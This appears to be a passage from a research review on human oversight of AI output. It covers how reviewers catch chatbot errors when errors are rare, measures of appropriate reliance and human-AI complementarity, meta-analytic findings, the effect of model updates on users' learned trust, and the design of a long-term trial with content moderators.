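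These comparisons are observational, so the conditions may have differed in something other than the help. Still, the same pattern appeared with both kinds of help, and hiding which answer Sonnet preferred did not prevent it. On questions about whether a model was lying, Sonnet's first choice was sometimes wrong when another candidate was right. In those cases, raters who picked one of the candidates chose the right one only 11% of the time. They had not seen Sonnet's ranking, so the wrong answer must have looked better to them too.

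*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reported a similar imbalance in an earlier experiment. Seeing an AI's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right. On questions it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The imbalance did not appear when people answered parts of the question without seeing the AI's answers.

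Giving people evidence and leaving the verdict to them may therefore help. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found that people checking facts relied too much on an AI when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. *ExCritique* (2026) describes an interactive tool for examining AI-written explanations that also leaves the judging to people. People who used it found more faulty explanations than people with a simpler tool.

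Neither McAleese's team nor Shi's tested whether people found more errors on their own after working with an AI's help. People might learn from an AI critic what to look for, or they might get used to waiting for its objections.

### When errors are rare

Experiments usually include many wrong answers, while a good chatbot may seldom be wrong. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 answers, of which 20 are wrong. She flags 80% of the wrong answers (16) and 5% of the right ones (49). Only about a quarter of her 65 flags are correct, even though she is good at the task.

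The table compares her with three other reviewers of the same 1,000 answers. The last row uses the rates for missing steps from *Critical or Compliant?*.

| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Answers flagged | Real errors flagged | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer above | 80% | 5% | 65 | 16 | 4 |
| More suspicious | 90% | 10% | 116 | 18 | 2 |
| More cautious | 60% | 1.3% | 25 | 12 | 8 |
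| Looking for missing steps | 39.4% | 15.5% | 160 | 8 | 12 |

The first three reviewers have almost the same sensitivity, with a d′ of about 2.5, and differ mainly in their criterion. A critic that objects readily could turn the first reviewer into the more suspicious one. She would catch two more errors and raise 49 more false alarms, which might be worthwhile for medical advice but not for restaurant tips.

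Long experience with mostly correct answers might make people more reluctant to report an error. Vision scientists have found that people who search images, such as X-rays of luggage, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. One explanation is that people who rarely find a target come to need more evidence before they report one. They may also stop searching sooner.

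Such caution can be reasonable, since the cautious reviewer makes about 21 mistakes in 1,000 answers, counting both misses and false alarms, while the first reviewer makes 53. This caution becomes harmful when missing an error is much worse than raising a false alarm.

The experiments on AI answers do not show whether the prevalence effect occurs when people read text. About half of the answers in Wen's reading task were wrong, as were about a third of Sonnet's answers in Shi's experiment. The people who judged moral explanations saw only one each, so they could not get used to errors being rare. Someone who reviews hundreds of mostly correct answers a day might catch a smaller share of the errors than these studies suggest.

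Even so, a more accurate chatbot would usually be safer. If a developer cut wrong answers from 100 to 20 in every 1,000, and the share the reviewer caught fell from 80% to 60% as a result, she would miss eight errors instead of 20.

An employer could counter the effect by mixing in answers with planted errors, like the bugs McAleese's contractors inserted. Errors would then seem less rare, and the reviewer could learn which planted ones she had missed, feedback she seldom gets on real errors. But McAleese and colleagues found that planted bugs differed from the ones models make naturally, so she might become good at finding only the planted kind.

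## Measuring whether people and AI systems work well together

A reviewer who has learned to catch more of a chatbot's errors may still overrule so many of its correct answers that the chatbot would do better alone. To check for this, researchers need to score the person alone, the AI alone and the pair on the same task. Complementarity means that the pair does better than either of them alone. Augmentation means only that the pair does better than the person alone, so the AI alone may still do as well as the pair or better.

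### Thirty disagreements

Suppose Mara and her detection program judge 100 difficult portraits. The program alone is right on 80. Mara alone is right on 70, including 10 of the 20 that the program gets wrong. If she always follows the program, the pair gets 80 right. If she always knew whether to believe the program or herself, the pair would get 90 right.

Mara and the program agree on 70 portraits, of which they get 60 right and 10 wrong. The pair's score therefore depends on the other 30, where the program is right on 20 and Mara on 10. If she sided with the program on a random half of these, she would get 15 of them right, and the pair would score 75. Siding with it more often would raise the score, but never above the program's own score of 80 if she chose at random. To beat the program, she has to be fairly good at telling which of its verdicts on these 30 portraits are right. If she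 accepted 40% of the wrong ones, for example, she would have to accept more than 70% of the right ones.

### Two rates of appropriate reliance

Researchers call it appropriate reliance when people follow good advice and reject bad advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured it. About half used a pair of rates that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023:

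relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice

relative self-reliance = correct answers kept ÷ all cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice

Both rates exclude cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), which uses the same rates, explains that such cases do not clearly show whether the person relied on the AI. Overreliance in the strict sense is 100% minus relative self-reliance.

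In Mara's case, the pair's score is 60 + 20 × relative AI reliance + 10 × relative self-reliance. Signal detection theory also applies to these rates. A switch to correct advice counts as a hit, and a switch to wrong advice counts as a false alarm. d′ then measures how well she tells right advice from wrong, and the criterion measures how reluctant she is to switch.

| How Mara handles disagreements | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | d′ | Criterion | Pair's score |
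|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the program | 100% | 0% | – | – | 80 |
| Never follows it | 0% | 100% | – | – | 70 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| Switches in a balanced way | 80% | 80% | 1.68 | 0 | 84 |
| Switches readily | 95% | 50% | 1.64 | −0.82 | 84 |
| Switches reluctantly | 50% | 95% | 1.64 | 0.82 | 79.5 |
| Always chooses correctly | 100% | 100% | – | – | 90 |

Mara is about equally good at judging the advice whether she switches readily, reluctantly or in a balanced way. But if she switches reluctantly, the pair does slightly worse than the program alone, because the program is right in two thirds of their disagreements. She could fix this by trusting the program more, without learning more about when it fails.

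So a higher score does not prove that people have become better at judging advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one way of presenting the advice and by 3.8 with another. However, the explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. People may just have become more willing to follow an AI that was usually right. In an experiment in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), people instead became less willing to follow the advice. Three interventions reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but they generally did not help people tell good advice from bad.

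The two rates cover only four of the eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer that Raees and Papangelis list. They leave out cases where the person and the AI system both start with the right answer and the person then abandons it. They also leave out cases where both start with a wrong answer and the person finds the correct one by talking the case through with a chatbot. Because this can happen, a pair can in principle do better than Mara's limit of 90.

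### What the experiments have found

Most human-AI pairs in published experiments have not achieved complementarity. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) is an update on generative AI. Both papers express results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size.

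| | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Pair compared with the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Pair compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| 95% confidence interval for that comparison | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |
| Results behind that comparison | 370 | 171 |

AI helped people in both analyses, but on average the pairs did worse than the better partner would have done alone. The confidence intervals overlap, so the figures do not show that pairs have become worse since 2024. The comparison is also slightly biased against the pairs, because when the person and the AI are about equally good, the one with the higher measured score was probably a little lucky.

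In the 2024 analysis, the result depended on the task. The pair did worse than the better partner alone when choosing among fixed options (−0.27), but better when creating something, such as a text or an image (0.19). The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain on creative tasks was not, because it rested on only 34 results. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines parts that people do better, such as having the idea for a picture, with routine parts that an AI can fill in. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice.

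Pairs achieved complementarity when the person alone was better than the AI alone (0.46), but not when the AI was better (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which an AI was 73% accurate on different tasks. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to follow it every time. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

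The people judging hotel reviews had opportunities to improve on the AI. If their errors were independent of the AI's, at least one of them, the person or the AI, was right on about 88% of the reviews, compared with 95% of the bird pictures. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at deciding when to trust the AI, which would explain why the people judging reviews missed these opportunities.

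One way around this problem is to give the person and the AI different parts of the task. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis divided the task in a fixed way, too few to show whether it helps. In the update, experiments with some division of labour came closer to complementarity. But they also differed from the other experiments in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues call for controlled experiments to test whether dividing the task helps.

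The update has other weaknesses. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Fewer than one in ten of the update's 1,955 results came from an experiment that also tested the AI alone, so most of this research cannot show whether a pair achieved complementarity. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians with a language model did not always beat the model alone, and it recommends trials in ordinary clinical work.

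When the law or ethics requires a person to decide, an employer cannot use the AI alone, so whether the AI improves that person's decisions is a better standard than complementarity.

### Too little time to learn

The average result may also be poor because participants had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger and colleagues reanalysed the 74 papers from 2024 and found that studies typically had a single session and no practice, with a median of 30 trials. No study had directly tested the effect of feedback, so they compared studies with and without it.

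In studies that gave people feedback, human-AI pairs did somewhat better relative to the better partner, but the evidence was weak. The difference was clearer when the AI also explained its advice. With explanations and feedback, pairs tended to beat the better partner (0.30, 95% interval −0.18 to 0.48). With explanations alone, they did worse than the better partner (−0.31, −0.48 to −0.11). Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. That is plausible, but only 24 results came from studies with both explanations and feedback, and researchers who give feedback may also choose tasks that are easier to learn.

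### When a better model makes the pair worse

People who have learned when to trust an AI may have to relearn this when the developer updates it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor does not know this and keeps following its advice on them.

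Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with online workers who played a game. An AI called Marvin classified each of 150 objects as defective or not. Workers earned 4 cents if they accepted a correct answer and lost 16 cents if they accepted a wrong one. They could instead have the object checked perfectly, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a worker who always accepted its answers would break even. To earn money, workers had to discover which objects it got wrong, for example all the blue squares.

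After 75 objects, some workers got a version of Marvin that was right 85% of the time. For one group, the new version made mistakes only on objects the old one also got wrong, such as small blue squares. These workers did better than workers who had no update. For another group, the new version made some new mistakes, and these workers did worse than those who kept the less accurate Marvin. Their results stabilized again once they had learned the new pattern of mistakes.

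Workers can earn less after an AI system improves if they keep relying on it in the same way. A worker who knew exactly when the old Marvin failed would earn an average of 3.2 cents per object. The new version was more accurate, but if all its mistakes were on objects that the old one had judged correctly, a worker who kept the old rule would accept 65 correct answers and 15 wrong ones out of every 100 objects. Her average earnings would fall to 0.2 cents per object.

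Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In this example it is 65 out of 80, or 81%. When they retrained simple prediction programs on more data, for tasks such as predicting deaths in hospital, compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%. Penalizing new errors during training raised compatibility, and the first gains came with little loss of accuracy.

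Marvin's errors were unusually easy to learn in the game, because they followed a simple rule and workers saw the result of each choice. A chatbot's errors are less regular, so its users may have less precise expectations that an update could violate. They may also take longer to notice that their expectations are out of date, because they seldom get such quick feedback.

### Studies that follow people for months

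A few studies have followed people for longer than one session. *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) describes six in which people rated the creditworthiness of companies in three sessions. They gave a first estimate, saw the AI's and could then revise their own. Over time, their first estimates moved closer to the AI's. The researchers' summary, *The Confidence Equation* (Journal of Management Studies), adds that accuracy rose and that results were broadly similar for full-time employees. People still gave their own first estimates a lot of weight.

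An earlier conference paper, *When Can AI Reduce Individuals’ Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2022), gives more detail on two experiments of this kind, with 257 business students in all. Each student rated 30 companies over about two months and accepted the AI's advice on about a third of them. After each session of ten companies, students learned only their overall result, so they could not tell which companies the AI had misjudged.

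Every student in these two experiments received AI advice, which makes the movement towards the AI hard to interpret. If practice alone had made the students better at rating companies, their estimates would usually have moved closer to the AI's anyway, because the AI was more accurate than they were. A group that practised without AI would have shown how much of the change came from practice. The students also had no later test without the AI, so the experiments do not show whether they kept what they had learned.

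*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university three times in six months. The share who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. Participants also attempted four mathematical problems. Their accuracy was 95% on a simple percentage question and 48% on the hardest problem, which involved optimization. This difference reflects the difficulty of the problems and does not show that anyone's ability declined over time.

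The study by Hümmer and colleagues provides little evidence about how individuals changed, because its surveys had 21, 36 and 23 participants, some people left or joined between surveys, and there was no comparison group. The surveys asked people whether they could prove that an AI's solution was correct, but the study did not test whether they could. Hümmer and colleagues suggest that future studies test whether people can find errors deliberately placed in AI solutions.

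In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (September 2026), De Jong argues that even the longer studies leave out the most important outcome, which is whether people can still reason well without the AI. These studies track whether people trust and rely on it appropriately. De Jong reports no new experiment, but considers what happens when software makes people stop and think, for instance by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's. People may get used to such prompts and answer them without thinking, or they may come to reflect only when prompted. A test of unaided skill should therefore remove the prompts as well as the AI's advice.

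Researchers can run randomised trials that last for months. The Oxford Internet Institute's *The Social Effects of AI Interaction* describes one scheduled for 2026, in which people use language models in different ways. The trial will measure how they come to see and treat other people, so it will not show whether they become better at judging AI output.

### A study that could separate the explanations

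Mara's employer could run a trial that fills these gaps. It would hire 600 new moderators and randomly assign half to work with the detection program and half without it. Half of each group, chosen at random, would learn the correct answers for a sample of portraits whose origin the company knows. All 600 would work for six months, then spend a seventh month without the program.

After three months, half of the moderators using the program would get a new version that is more accurate but makes different mistakes. Half of those who had worked alone would start using the new version at the same time. If the experienced users did worse with it than the newcomers, the likely cause would be expectations they had formed with the old version. If both groups did badly, the new version might be harder to work with.

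Everyone would take an unaided test of 200 new portraits, half of them fake, at the start and after three, six and seven months. The table shows which rival explanation each part of the trial would rule out.

| Part of the trial | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| Random assignment to the program | People who choose to use AI were already more skilled or more trusting |
| Moderators who work alone over the same period | Practice or a change in the portraits caused the result |
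| Six months of use | The change is only a first reaction to a new tool |
| Unaided tests before and after | The pair improved, but the person did not |
| A further test in the seventh month | A temporary lapse of attention looks like a lost skill |
| Random access to correct answers | People improved through exposure or by copying the program, without needing the truth |
| A new version halfway through | People learned one version's habits and not a general skill |
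| Separate measures of d′ and the criterion | People became more suspicious or more compliant, but no better at telling cases apart |

The researchers would need d′ and the criterion both for calling portraits fake in the unaided tests and for switching to the program's advice during the work. To measure switching, they would sometimes have moderators answer before seeing the program's verdict. They would also score the program alone on these portraits to test for complementarity.

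Different kinds of adaptation would produce different results. If moderators who used the program improved only at judging its advice, they would have adjusted how much they trusted it without getting better at spotting fakes. If their unaided d′ fell below that of moderators who had always worked alone, the program would have made them worse at working without it. A recovery in the seventh month would suggest a temporary lapse of attention, which the Norwegian colonoscopy trial could not have detected. But the recovery could also come from renewed practice helping to restore a lost skill.

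The trial would have to be large to detect modest losses. If changes in d′ vary between moderators with a standard deviation of 0.4, the researchers would need about 110 people on each side of a comparison for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15. For a moderator with a neutral criterion, a loss of that size would lower unaided accuracy from 80% to about 78%. Starting with 150 people in each of the four groups would allow for some of them quitting. But if many more quit in one group than in another, the groups would no longer be comparable.

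Moderators who received correct answers might also tell their colleagues what to look for, which would shrink the difference between the groups. The company could avoid this by assigning whole offices to each condition, but it would then need more people, because moderators in the same office tend to resemble one another.

An unaided test in which half the portraits are fake measures ability efficiently, but it would not show how many fakes people miss when fakes are rare. The company could measure that by adding a few known fakes to the moderators' ordinary work. It would also have to keep the program unchanged between planned updates. Otherwise, an unannounced update could change the moderators' results, and the researchers might mistake this for a change in the moderators themselves.
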